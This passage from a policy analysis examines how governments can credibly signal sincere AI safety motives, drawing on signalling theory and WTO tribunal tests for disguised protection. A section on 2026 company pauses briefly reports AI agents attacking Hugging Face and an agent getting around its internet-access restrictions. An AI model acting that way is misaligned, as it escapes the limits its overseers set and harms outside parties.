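- Reducible costs: the state pays at once but can recover some of the cost by behaving as it promised. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A refundable deposit would be a purer case.

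Real signals usually mix these kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. A government's cap on its own firms also mixes them, because the firms lose sales every year and the government would look dishonest if it lifted the cap without a reason.

CSET studied how governments can reveal their intentions about AI in general, and several of its examples would do little to separate a safety motive from a protectionist one. Public testing facilities are expensive, but they also help domestic firms improve their products. CSET lists licensing requirements as a sunk cost, yet established companies may welcome a licence that newcomers struggle to get. To separate the two motives, a measure has to set back whatever an insincere state is suspected of wanting, and large public spending may not do that.

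Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. He varied the kind of cost that X paid and its size, on a scale from 0 to 10. The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

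| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost was no better than none. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests the sender was unwilling to send a full one. If the same holds for AI, a nominal cap on domestic firms might gain a government no credibility. Only reducible costs improved credibility whether small or large, possibly because people expect a state to want to recover its spending. Installment costs did worst, and their rise from 4.00 to 4.35 was too small to rule out chance.

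These results are only a rough guide to safety restrictions. Quek tested threats rather than promises of restraint, and his participants were ordinary Americans judging imaginary countries. The rows are also hard to compare, because a threat that cost nothing scored from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how he worded it.

### When the insincere state pays too

The cap in the first example worked because few insincere states would accept it. Whether that is realistic depends on what they would gain. Suppose a cap costs the proposer 10 units of income and persuades other states to adopt caps of their own. A sincere state values the reduced danger at 15. An insincere state values only the extra sales its firms make while foreign rivals hold back, which are worth 6. Only the sincere state would accept the cap.

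But a commercial lead can last. If the extra sales are worth 6 a year for five years, the insincere state gains 30 and will accept a cap that costs it 10. An observer who realised this might expect 65 per cent of insincere states to accept the cap, rather than 20 per cent. Acceptance would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the state is sincere from 40 per cent to only 42.

Demanding a bigger sacrifice doesn't help distinguish sincere states from insincere ones. If the cap costs 20, the sincere state refuses it because it values the reduced danger at only 15. The insincere state still gains overall, so accepting the harsher cap would show bad faith.

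Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about military power in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, to threaten their survival. A restrained America and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack while they were still building such systems. The aggressive one would have more to gain, because it could later dominate everyone else. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained America would accept, and wait until it had built them.

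The argument concerns restraint in using AI, not the reasons for restricting it, so applying it to safety motives is an inference. The inference seems sound where observers suspect a strategic motive, because nobody can name a sum that a state would not pay for lasting military dominance. It is weaker where they suspect a commercial motive, because the profits from a protected market are limited and a state could in principle give up more than its firms would gain. A costly restriction can therefore be better evidence against protectionism than against strategic ambition.

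### Why reassurance is hard

Reassurance is a state's attempt to convince another that their aims are compatible. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, compares it with the opposite task, exaggerating disagreement with a rival to extract concessions, and concludes that reassurance is generally harder. He identifies three barriers that other scholars overlooked when they assumed that a well-meaning state could always find a signal that a hostile one would not copy.

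Yoder writes about states in general and doesn't discuss AI. His barriers work differently depending on whether the state proposing a freeze on frontier AI is a leader or a laggard.

#### Power shifts

A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which worked within American-led institutions. Some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have done so, because cooperation kept its economy growing and avoided containment. China therefore found it very hard to reassure the United States, which began to hedge against it.

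A state that lags in AI may depend on foreign chips and fear sanctions, so its support for a freeze shows little about what it would support once it had caught up.

If a leading state's lead is growing, it counts as a rising state, and its promises have the same weakness. If its lead is shrinking, other states have better evidence, because they can look at what it did when nobody could constrain it. They have reason to be suspicious if it wanted no limits on itself when it was far ahead but wants a freeze now that rivals are close. The timing isn't conclusive, because the systems may also have become more dangerous in the meantime. That is roughly Amodei's explanation for wanting to slow down in 2026 but not in 2023.

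#### Costs to honest states

In theory, tied hands make the best signal because they do an honest state no harm. But Yoder finds few pure examples among signals meant to reassure. A state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable even if it never meant to attack anyone, so a peaceful government may refuse to make the cuts that would prove its intentions. He adds that signing an arms control agreement is a credible signal only if the agreement favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that improved its own relative position.

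The design of a freeze affects what a state gives up by proposing it. If every country must stop where it is, the leader keeps its lead and the laggard loses its chance to catch up. If the freeze instead caps every country at the leader's current level, the leader must stop while the laggard can continue until it catches up. A leader that proposes the common cap, or a laggard that proposes stopping where it is, gives up something valuable. A state that proposes the version that favors it gives others little reason to believe that its motive is safety.

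But a sincere leader may reject the common ceiling because it fears what the laggard would do as an equal. Suppose this fear cuts the share of sincere states that would accept such a limit from 70 per cent to 30, while 20 per cent of insincere ones would still accept it. Acceptance then raises the estimated chance that the leader is sincere from 40 per cent to only 50, and refusal lowers it to 37. A sincere laggard could likewise refuse to stop where it is if it didn't trust the leader to stop as well.

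Weaker states also have an incentive to let stronger ones pay for things that benefit everyone. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open trading system. The British could not tell whether the Americans wanted to overturn that system or just wanted Britain to bear the burden of maintaining it. The motives of a state that trails in AI and leaves expensive safety research to the leader are equally hard to judge, because it may share the leader's fears but prefer not to pay.

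#### Issue ambiguity

Issue ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several aims an act serves. Yoder lists four reasons why China might want to control the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control over shipping and national identity. The United States cares a lot about some of these and very little about others. A hostile state has an incentive to name whichever reason will worry other states least. In the 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany told Britain and France that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans.

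A leading state with strategic aims will prefer to call a freeze a safety measure, because preventing accidents doesn't threaten other states. A lagging state that mainly fears being left behind will do the same. Both could therefore misstate their reasons for supporting a freeze, and the freeze could still reduce the danger.

The ambiguity can also make a state look worse than it is. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Britain quarrelled over several issues in the Western Hemisphere. Once the United States had got its way on those, the two countries turned out to agree on most of what mattered to Britain. Similarly, a government's anger about chip controls may reveal how it feels about chips, but not whether it would cooperate to prevent an AI accident.

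Talk carries information when the speaker gives something up by saying it. Yoder cites work by Robert Trager, who modelled two states bargaining over two issues. A state that says it cares more about one issue gives up some chance of winning the other, so its rival can believe the claim. By the same logic, a leader that says it wants to stay ahead makes its safety proposals less persuasive. That is a reason to believe Amodei when he says he wants a large American lead.

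#### A way to weaken the incentive to pretend

Yoder doesn't think reassurance is impossible. One remedy he suggests is for the suspicious state to keep up limited opposition whatever the other state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. For example, a government that accepted a foreign proposal for a freeze could keep funding its own AI developers within the limits. In the earlier example, the insincere state had to give up 10 under a cap and expected to gain 30 from it. If continued competition cut that gain to 8, the insincere state would no longer benefit from the cap, but a sincere state that still valued the reduced danger at 15 would. The suspicious state would also lose less if it had misjudged the proposer.

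### Promises that outlast a government

Advanced AI could make the power shift problem much worse. Patell and Guest consider a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way indefinitely across every form of power. They doubt that any country could obtain one, but rivals may fear it anyway. In their version of the problem, penalties that look large today may not matter to a state that has become so strong. If AI made a country vastly richer, a fine of billions would be trivial, and a country that no longer needed others would care much less about its reputation.

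A freeze changes this problem because nobody gains such an advantage while it holds. The danger comes when the freeze ends or a state secretly breaks it, so a promise about what happens then is worth less than one about what happens during the freeze.

Models of signalling usually assume that a state's aims stay the same. The type shift problem is that those aims can change, because officials leave office and those who stay can change their minds. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of overwhelming power may itself make a government more aggressive. Suppose a cap has convinced an observer that the present government is 70 per cent likely to be sincere. If there is an even chance that a new government takes over before the promise matters, and the observer would consider a new government only 40 per cent likely to be sincere, then the chance that whichever government is in power at that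 point is sincere is 55 per cent. The worry is realistic, since the United States rescinded its January 2025 chip controls after a change of administration.

Regular diplomacy may have some value here, even though it is mostly cheap talk. If officials repeat the same aims over several years, that is some evidence that the aims haven't changed, and a shift in tone may be an early sign that they have.

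Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would last. The United States then only has to make its good intentions plausible enough that war looks like the worse choice. The same should be true of a safety restriction. A government that thought a proposer 55 per cent likely to be sincere might accept a one-year limit but refuse a permanent one.

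If a government proved that it fears losing control of AI, it would rebut the charge that it is using the danger as a pretext. But this wouldn't answer Patell and Guest's question, because the government could still plan to dominate its rivals.

### Do voters punish broken assurances?

A promise ties a state's hands only if someone will punish the state for breaking it. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, and most of their research on it concerns leaders who make threats and then back down. A government that says it will restrict its own AI developers is promising restraint instead, and the evidence on whether governments are punished for breaking such promises is mixed.

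In 2015 Jack Levy and colleagues argued, in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, that if voters dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In their survey experiment, Americans disapproved more of a president who broke such a promise. Quek published an experiment with a similar result in 2017. But when Makito Takei and Philip Paolino repeated the Levy experiment in 2023, they did not find the effect. A 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which Patell and Guest cite, again suggests that audience costs can make assurances credible.

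In the study closest to AI restrictions, which is about trade, Chaudoin (2012) told randomly chosen respondents that their leader had broken a trade agreement. People who already supported or opposed free trade hardly reacted, and only those without an opinion on trade policy minded the inconsistency. If voters treat AI the same way, a promise to limit it would bind a government least when the issue was most contested, because most people would already have taken a side.

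The foreign government must also understand that the leader would suffer politically at home. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports a survey of 1,404 Americans that tested whether people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader would suffer politically for backing down. The respondents did recognise this, though this experiment was again about threats rather than restrictions.

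Yoder doubts that the positive results apply to long-term reassurance. The experiments simulate short crises in which an assurance accompanies a threat, whereas a rising power has to reassure others for years and under several leaders. He also notes that voters tend to punish concessions more than shows of strength. Few Americans seem likely to vote against a president for lifting an AI freeze early if the president said that China was catching up. Allies might object, but that would matter only if the United States needed them and they could turn to someone else.

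### How governments judge each other in practice

All this assumes an observer who notices the right evidence and weighs it carefully. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied what governments have actually relied on, using 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: how the Carter administration judged Soviet intentions as détente collapsed, how the Reagan administration did so at the end of the Cold War, and how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions before the Second World War.

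She compared three explanations. In the behaviour thesis, observers learn from a rival's costly actions, as signalling theory predicts. In the capabilities thesis, they look at its weapons. She found mixed support for both and stronger evidence for her own "selective attention thesis", in which personal biases and organisational habits determine which signs a leader or an intelligence service treats as credible.

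Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* describes research that found political leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially private meetings with their counterparts, and often ignored their own experts. Intelligence analysts concentrated instead on factors such as military capability.

A cap on AI training could easily fail to impress either leaders or analysts. It is a technical rule about computing power, so it lacks the force of a personal meeting. Analysts who assess a rival by what it can build might dismiss a cap that left all the rival's chips in place. If Yarhi-Milo's findings hold for AI, a state that wants other governments to notice what it has given up may have to explain this to their leaders in person and give their analysts figures. But her cases all concern military rivals, so they don't show how governments judge a suspected commercial motive.

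### What the company pauses showed

In 2026 two American companies made visible sacrifices. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

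Both companies lost time in a close race by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of their motives than a speech would be. But the pauses followed embarrassing failures, and a company that cared only about lawsuits, customers and regulators would probably have paused too. The pauses also lasted only weeks. They suggest that both companies took the immediate problem seriously, but they aren't strong evidence that either would accept a long slowdown.

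Anthropic's decision in April to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public is somewhat stronger evidence, because the company acted before any public disaster. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. Withholding the model presumably cost Anthropic some sales, though the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities.

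Companies, like governments, can change their aims. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. A critic quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". Anthropic nevertheless paused some training that summer. Anyone who relied on the promise alone would have trusted the company too much before the change and perhaps too little after it.

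The American companies' pauses are weak evidence about the US government's motives. CSET warns that private companies' interests may conflict with those of their home countries. Suppose a Chinese official thought Washington 40 per cent likely to be sincere about AI safety. The pauses should change that estimate only if American companies are more likely to pause under a sincere government than under an insincere one. The companies' agents would have misbehaved under either government, and the companies would have had the same reasons to pause, so the estimate should stay close to 40 per cent.

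The US government's own conduct suggested that it didn't share the companies' reasons for caution. Trump denounced the calls for a slowdown within weeks of OpenAI's first pause. Washington also restricted access to Anthropic's models through export controls, which CSET's *AI Governance* page describes as an unprecedented use of those controls. But the government could control where Anthropic's products went without adopting the company's reasons for caution.

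The pauses are indirect evidence of the danger. The people who know these models best thought the problems serious enough to justify a delay, which makes it harder to claim that a government citing the same problems has invented them. The government could still be using a real danger as a pretext.

Chinese observers who associate American companies with the state may read more into the pauses than they should. American officials could make the same mistake about a Chinese company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that messages and actions from government and industry together can be a powerful signal, but the government contributed little here. The US government could have sent its own signal by making the pauses mandatory for all American developers and keeping them in force while Chinese companies caught up.

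## How do trade tribunals tell a safety rule from disguised protection?

Trade tribunals have spent decades judging whether restrictions are pretexts. Governments restrict foreign food, tyres and cigarettes in the name of health, and exporters complain that the real purpose is to help domestic producers. The tribunals examine how the government wrote the rule: which products it covers and exempts, and whether the exemptions have anything to do with the danger. They pay little attention to what the government gives up by imposing the restriction, which is the evidence used in signalling theory.

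The tribunals work under the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member that thinks another has broken a WTO agreement can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to hear the case. Until December 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the oldest of the agreements, dates from 1947 and covers trade in goods.

### A listed aim, a sufficient link and the chapeau

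The complaining country must first show that the rule breaks an ordinary obligation, such as the duty to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. If it succeeds, the defending government can invoke GATT Article XX, which excuses measures that serve certain purposes. The defender then carries the burden of proof, according to panel rulings from 1984 and 1989 cited in the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*, a guide to the article's text and early cases.

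A panel takes the defence in three steps:

1. The measure must serve an aim on the article's list. The ten entries include protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, and conserving exhaustible natural resources. National security isn't among them.
2. The measure must have a sufficient link to the aim. A health measure has to be "necessary". A conservation measure need only relate to conservation, but the government must also restrict its own production or consumption.
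3. The measure must satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph that forbids abuse of the exceptions. A government may not apply its measure as a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on international trade.

Panels decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing how much it contributes to its aim, how important that aim is and how much trade it blocks. They then ask whether the government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. Thailand failed this test in 1990. It had banned foreign cigarettes while Thai cigarettes stayed on sale, and argued that additives might make American cigarettes more harmful. The panel heard an expert from the World Health Organization, accepted that smoking is a serious danger and agreed that governments may put health before trade. But it found the ban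 unnecessary, because Thailand could have made every manufacturer disclose its ingredients and banned harmful additives in all cigarettes.

Negotiators added the chapeau because they expected governments to use the exceptions as pretexts for protection. In October 1946 the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that governments often misused health clauses for "indirect protection". One draft of the health exception required the importing country to have corresponding safeguards at home. Negotiators dropped that condition, partly because it would be hard to implement and partly because they thought the chapeau would prevent abuse. A government can therefore use the health exception without restricting its own producers in the same way, but it needs a good reason for sparing them.

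Early panels read "disguised" almost literally. In 1982 one found that an American ban on Canadian tuna was not a disguised restriction, noting that the United States had publicly announced it as a trade measure. Canada objected that an announcement shouldn't be enough, and it was right, because any protectionist government could pass that test by publishing its rule. In 1996 the Appellate Body said that "disguised restriction" covers more than concealed restrictions.

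The trade lawyer Lorand Bartels disputes that the chapeau has a separate function. In a conclusion reprinted in IELP Blog's *GATT Article XX* (2015), he argues that the Appellate Body misunderstood it, because all the conditions in the article limit a member's right to adopt measures and so all guard against abuse. The Thai case supports him, because the panel dealt with the favourable treatment of domestic cigarettes under "necessary" and did not need the chapeau.

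### Brazil's exemption for its neighbours

The chapeau mattered more in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres given a new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones. Discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. The European Communities challenged the ban, and the Appellate Body accepted that it was necessary to protect health.

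But Brazil let in retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled in favour of Uruguay. The WTO panel saw nothing arbitrary in obeying a tribunal, and it noted that few tyres came in this way. The Appellate Body held that the reason for an exemption must relate to the aim of the measure, and the Mercosur ruling had nothing to do with the risks from mosquitoes or smoke. It also held that the small volume of imports did not excuse the exemption.

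Brazil therefore lost partly because of an exemption that seems to have had little to do with protecting Brazilian firms. A government can fail the chapeau because it has conflicting obligations. The Appellate Body also found it arbitrary that Brazilian courts had let domestic retreading companies import used tyres as raw material, even though these tyres created the same waste. This looks more like protection than the exemption does.

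### Why tribunals don't ask what legislators wanted

The Appellate Body explained its approach to intent in *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), a case about the GATT's ordinary rules on taxation. Japan taxed shochu, a local spirit, at lower rates than whisky, brandy and other spirits. A complainant had to prove that the drinks competed directly, that Japan taxed them differently, and that it did so in a way that protected domestic production.

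The WTO Appellate Body wrote that protection in this sense is "not an issue of intent". A panel needn't sort through and weigh the many reasons legislators and regulators often have for what they do. If a tax protects domestic producers, it doesn't matter whether anyone meant it to. The Appellate Body added that a measure's aim may be hard to establish, but its protective application usually shows in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure".

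An earlier panel had examined Japan's liquor taxes this way in 1987. It cited the much lower rates on shochu, the value-based taxes that applied to imported drinks but not to shochu, and the fact that almost all shochu came from Japan. The panel didn't need to know anyone's private thoughts to establish these facts. This approach also keeps a government from winning because its legislators were careful about what they said, or losing because one of them boasted to voters about helping local distillers.

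The panel and the Appellate Body rejected a test, favoured by some, under which a tax was protective only if it had both the aim and the effect of protecting domestic producers. This helps complainants, who don't have to prove bad faith. But a foreign ministry that wants to know whether a rival is sincere can't settle the question with a ruling that a tax protects local distillers.

### Health rules and scientific evidence

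Two agreements made after the GATT add detail for particular kinds of rule. Marceau and Trachtman explain in *A Map of the World Trade Organization Law of Domestic Regulation* that the three agreements together define how far governments are free to regulate goods.

The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers rules against pests, diseases, and contaminants in food. It doesn't apply to AI, but its tests are the most developed that trade law has for telling precaution from pretext. There are four main ones:

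- A government must base its measure on an assessment of the risk.
- It must be consistent. It may not set arbitrarily different levels of protection for comparable risks if the difference leads to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- It must not restrict trade more than it needs to. A measure fails if an alternative is technically and economically feasible, achieves the level of protection the government has chosen, and is significantly less restrictive.
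- If the scientific evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally on what is known, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

The last test is the most useful model for AI. It lets a government act before scientists agree, but a government that never looks for the missing evidence invites suspicion. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body distinguished uncertainty from insufficient evidence, and said that provisional measures are justified only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.

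### The warning signals in Australia's salmon ban

Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen salmon from abroad, saying that it could carry fish diseases. Canada complained, and the Appellate Body ruled on *Australia – Salmon* in 1998. The panel had listed several facts that together suggested a disguised restriction, calling some of them "warning signals" and others "additional factors". The WTO Appellate Body went through the list one by one:

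| Fact | What the Appellate Body made of it |
|---|---|
| Australia set arbitrarily different levels of protection for comparable risks | Accepted as a warning signal |
| The difference was large: a ban on salmon, but free entry for herring used as bait and live ornamental fish | Accepted as a separate signal because of its size |
| Australia had no proper risk assessment for the ban | Accepted as a strong indication |
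| The ban discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Rejected, because it repeated the first signal |
| A 1995 draft report recommended allowing imports under conditions, but the 1996 final report kept the ban without explaining the change | Accepted, together with other factors |
| Australia seemed to have no similar controls on moving salmon within the country | Accepted, but with little weight |

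No single fact would have been enough to show that the ban was a disguised restriction, as the panel had said of the missing risk assessment and the reversal of the draft report. Both tribunals reached that conclusion by considering the facts together.

The rejected factor shows how someone judging motives from a list of suspicious facts can count the same fact twice. Discrimination between fish followed automatically from the different levels of protection, so counting both would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with an AI rule, for example by counting an exemption for domestic firms once as favouritism and again as harm to foreigners.

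The Appellate Body also came close to a finding about motive, despite what it had said about intent two years earlier. It said that the lack of a risk assessment strongly indicates that a measure is "not really concerned" with protecting life or health. The panel went further and suggested that pressure to protect the Australian salmon industry might have prompted the reversal of the draft report.

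Canada's claim that Australia could have used a less restrictive measure failed, although Australia's own final report listed five options, from heat treatment to gutting the fish. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding on this claim, because the panel had compared the alternatives with Australia's heat-treatment requirement instead of the ban, but lacked the facts to settle the point itself. Australia lifted the ban on 19 July 1999 and announced new import rules, which Canada also challenged (Taylor 2000, *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*).

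### Cloves, menthol and technical rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers mandatory requirements for products, such as rules on their contents, labels and packaging. Article 2.1 forbids treating imports less favourably than similar domestic products. Article 2.2 says that a technical rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. Its examples of legitimate aims include national security, which GATT Article XX leaves out.

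The agreement has no list of exceptions like the one in Article XX, so in *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012) the Appellate Body made room for legitimate rules within the ban on discrimination itself. In 2009 the United States had banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, fruit and chocolate, because they attract young people to smoking. It exempted menthol. Clove cigarettes came mostly from Indonesia, while American companies made almost all the menthol cigarettes on the US market.

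Indonesia didn't prove that the ban was more restrictive than necessary, so the health case for banning flavours stood. But Indonesia won its discrimination claim. The Appellate Body said a rule may hurt imports if the harm comes only from a "legitimate regulatory distinction". To decide whether it did, the Appellate Body looked at the rule's design, structure and operation, and at whether the rule was even-handed. Menthol, which the ban exempted, also makes it easier for young people to start smoking. The United States argued that banning menthol would cause withdrawal symptoms among millions of smokers and create a black market. The Appellate Body replied that smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still get from ordinary cigarettes.

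The American fear of a black market could have been sincere. Menthol had about a quarter of the market and clove almost none, so a menthol ban would have disrupted far more people's habits. But a popular flavour also has a large industry behind it, and the exemption alone doesn't show whether the government was concerned for smokers or for manufacturers. The two governments settled in 2014, and the United States kept the ban and the exemption.

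Australia's requirement that tobacco companies use plain packaging survived a similar challenge. Third World Network reported that Honduras and the Dominican Republic failed to show that the requirement broke the agreements. It covered every brand, so Australia had no domestic exemption to justify.

Such victories are unusual. Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of the WTO, calculated that 96 per cent of defences under Article XX and its equivalent for services had failed. Japan's trade ministry, METI, also finds that few have succeeded. But complainants choose cases they expect to win, and a defence can fail because of one badly drafted exemption, so the failure rate doesn't show that nearly all health and environmental rules are pretexts.

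### National security and the good-faith test

A government that doesn't want a panel to examine its reasons can invoke GATT Article XXI, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken during war or another emergency in international relations. No panel had interpreted the article before 2019, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025).

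A case brought by Ukraine changed this. From 2016, Russia made Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic detour through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and it barred some goods from transit altogether. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel could only note that it had done so.

The United States sided with Russia on the law. It first wrote that the panel "lacks the authority to review" a security claim. It later clarified that the panel had jurisdiction but that the dispute was "non-justiciable", because no legal criteria exist for judging what a member considers essential to its security. Ukraine replied that this would let the defending state decide the outcome of its own case.

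In WTO's *Russia* (2019), the panel rejected the American position and divided the question into parts:

- The panel itself decides whether an emergency exists. One did here, because the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict.
- The member defines its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith. It may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely it has to explain what it is protecting.
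- The measure must be plausible as protection for those interests. It fails if it has too little to do with the emergency.
- If the measure passes, the member alone decides whether it is necessary.

Russia won, although the panel called its explanation only "minimally satisfactory". Ukraine had argued that the restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that Russia had responded directly to the agreement's entry into force, but considered this a partial explanation, since the agreement was connected to the breakdown in relations. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an analysis of the ruling, finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith.

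The panel and its critics could both be right, because the test requires a plausible security reason but allows a commercial one too. A government with no security reason fails the test, but it can pass even if its security reason is minor.

States have failed this test in later cases. In 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had no plausible connection with its security interests in its dispute with Qatar. In December 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency in international relations. The United States refused to accept that panels could decide such questions.

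### An invented AI rule

Suppose a country bans foreign AI models above a compute threshold and exempts domestic ones. The government says such models could help people make biological weapons.

The first difficulty is deciding which agreement applies. AI chips and servers are goods, so the GATT covers them and the TBT Agreement may cover product requirements. If customers use a model over the internet, its developer is probably supplying a service, which falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). WTO members have never settled whether a file sent across a border, such as a set of model weights, is a good or a service. Even for goods, the TBT Agreement might not apply to a compute threshold, because the threshold concerns how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do.

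A country's duties depend on whether an AI model counts as a good or a service. Under the GATT, it must treat similar foreign and domestic goods alike. Under the GATS, which covers services, it has that duty only in sectors where it has promised equal treatment. A country that made no such promise for the relevant computer services could favour its own models and might never need a defence, as long as it treated all foreign countries alike.

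If the government had made the promise, the complainant would easily show discrimination, because the rule distinguishes models by nationality. The government would then rely on the GATS version of the general exceptions, which also covers human life and health and has a similar chapeau. Preventing biological attacks fits one of the listed aims.

It would have trouble with necessity, for much the same reason as Thailand. A domestic model of equal ability could help an attacker just as much, and the government could test all models instead. The government's best reply would be that it can inspect domestic developers' computers and question their staff but can't do this abroad. That is a real difference in risk, but the complainant could propose admitting any foreign developer that accepts the same inspection, and the government would have to explain why this wouldn't work.

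If the rule survived that step, it would probably fail the chapeau. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the United States defended its bans on online betting as necessary to protect public morals. The Appellate Body accepted this, but an American statute appeared to let domestic companies take horse-racing bets online, and the United States couldn't show that the bans applied equally to those companies. The exemption for domestic AI models would be more obvious than the one for horse-racing bets.

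A careful drafter would avoid mentioning nationality. Suppose the largest domestic model used 9 units of computation and the leading foreign ones between 12 and 30. A ban on every model above 10 units would treat all developers alike on paper, yet stop only foreigners. The results would probably differ as follows:

| Version of the rule | Likely result | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|
| Bans foreign models above the threshold and exempts domestic ones | Fails unless the government shows that it can't make foreign developers safe by inspecting them | Strong sign of a protective or strategic motive |
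| Bans all models above 10 units, with no stated reason for choosing 10 | Depends on the risk evidence and on whether the government enforces the limit when a domestic model reaches it | Suspicious, but a sincere government might also stop at the level its own developers have tested |
| Requires all large models to pass the same safety test, and admits foreign developers that accept inspection | Likely to pass if foreigners can get tested as quickly and cheaply | Weak sign of sincerity, because a protectionist could also write it |

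The government might instead invoke security under the GATS version of Article XXI. That would suit its rule better in one respect, because a model's nationality matters much more to whether a foreign government could plant a hidden function in it than to whether it could help make a weapon. But after the 2022 steel rulings, ordinary rivalry over AI probably wouldn't count as an emergency, so the government would have to show a real crisis or a connection with military supplies.

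Changing defences in this way would be only weak evidence that the government had a strategic motive all along, because a sincere government's lawyers would also prefer the defence that leaves more to their client's judgement.

### Uncertain science

The panel in the Thai cigarette case could ask the World Health Organization about smoking and get a settled answer. No institution could tell a panel how likely a given AI model is to escape human control. Panels would strike down sincere precautions if they demanded a full risk assessment, and would uphold disguised protection if they accepted any expert's worry.

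Comparing similar risks avoids part of this problem. A panel didn't need to know how many teenagers would start smoking because of flavoured cigarettes to see that menthol and clove attracted them in similar ways. Similarly, it wouldn't need to know how dangerous a foreign model was to see that the government treated an equally capable domestic model differently. The comparison helps less when a rule burdens everyone equally but suits the home industry, because the panel then has to judge whether the danger justifies the burden.

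### A court without an appeal stage

Even a clear ruling may currently have no legal force. The Appellate Body has no members, because the United States has blocked appointments for years. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void" (Lester, *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*), leaving the dispute unresolved. The United States did this after a panel ruled for China in September 2020 against American tariffs. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did so again in February 2026, appealing a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits on the same day that it blocked new appointments.

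On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused for the 102nd time. According to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States refused because it believes the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. The United States says it has identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019.

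Reform is slow. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) found in September that nobody had reported any progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. Members have since held information sessions, including one in October on making panel reports final, which would remove the appeal problem.

The dispute system still works for governments that want it to. Some have joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, agreeing to send appeals to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Over the previous two years, members had brought 22 new disputes, accepted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other cases themselves.

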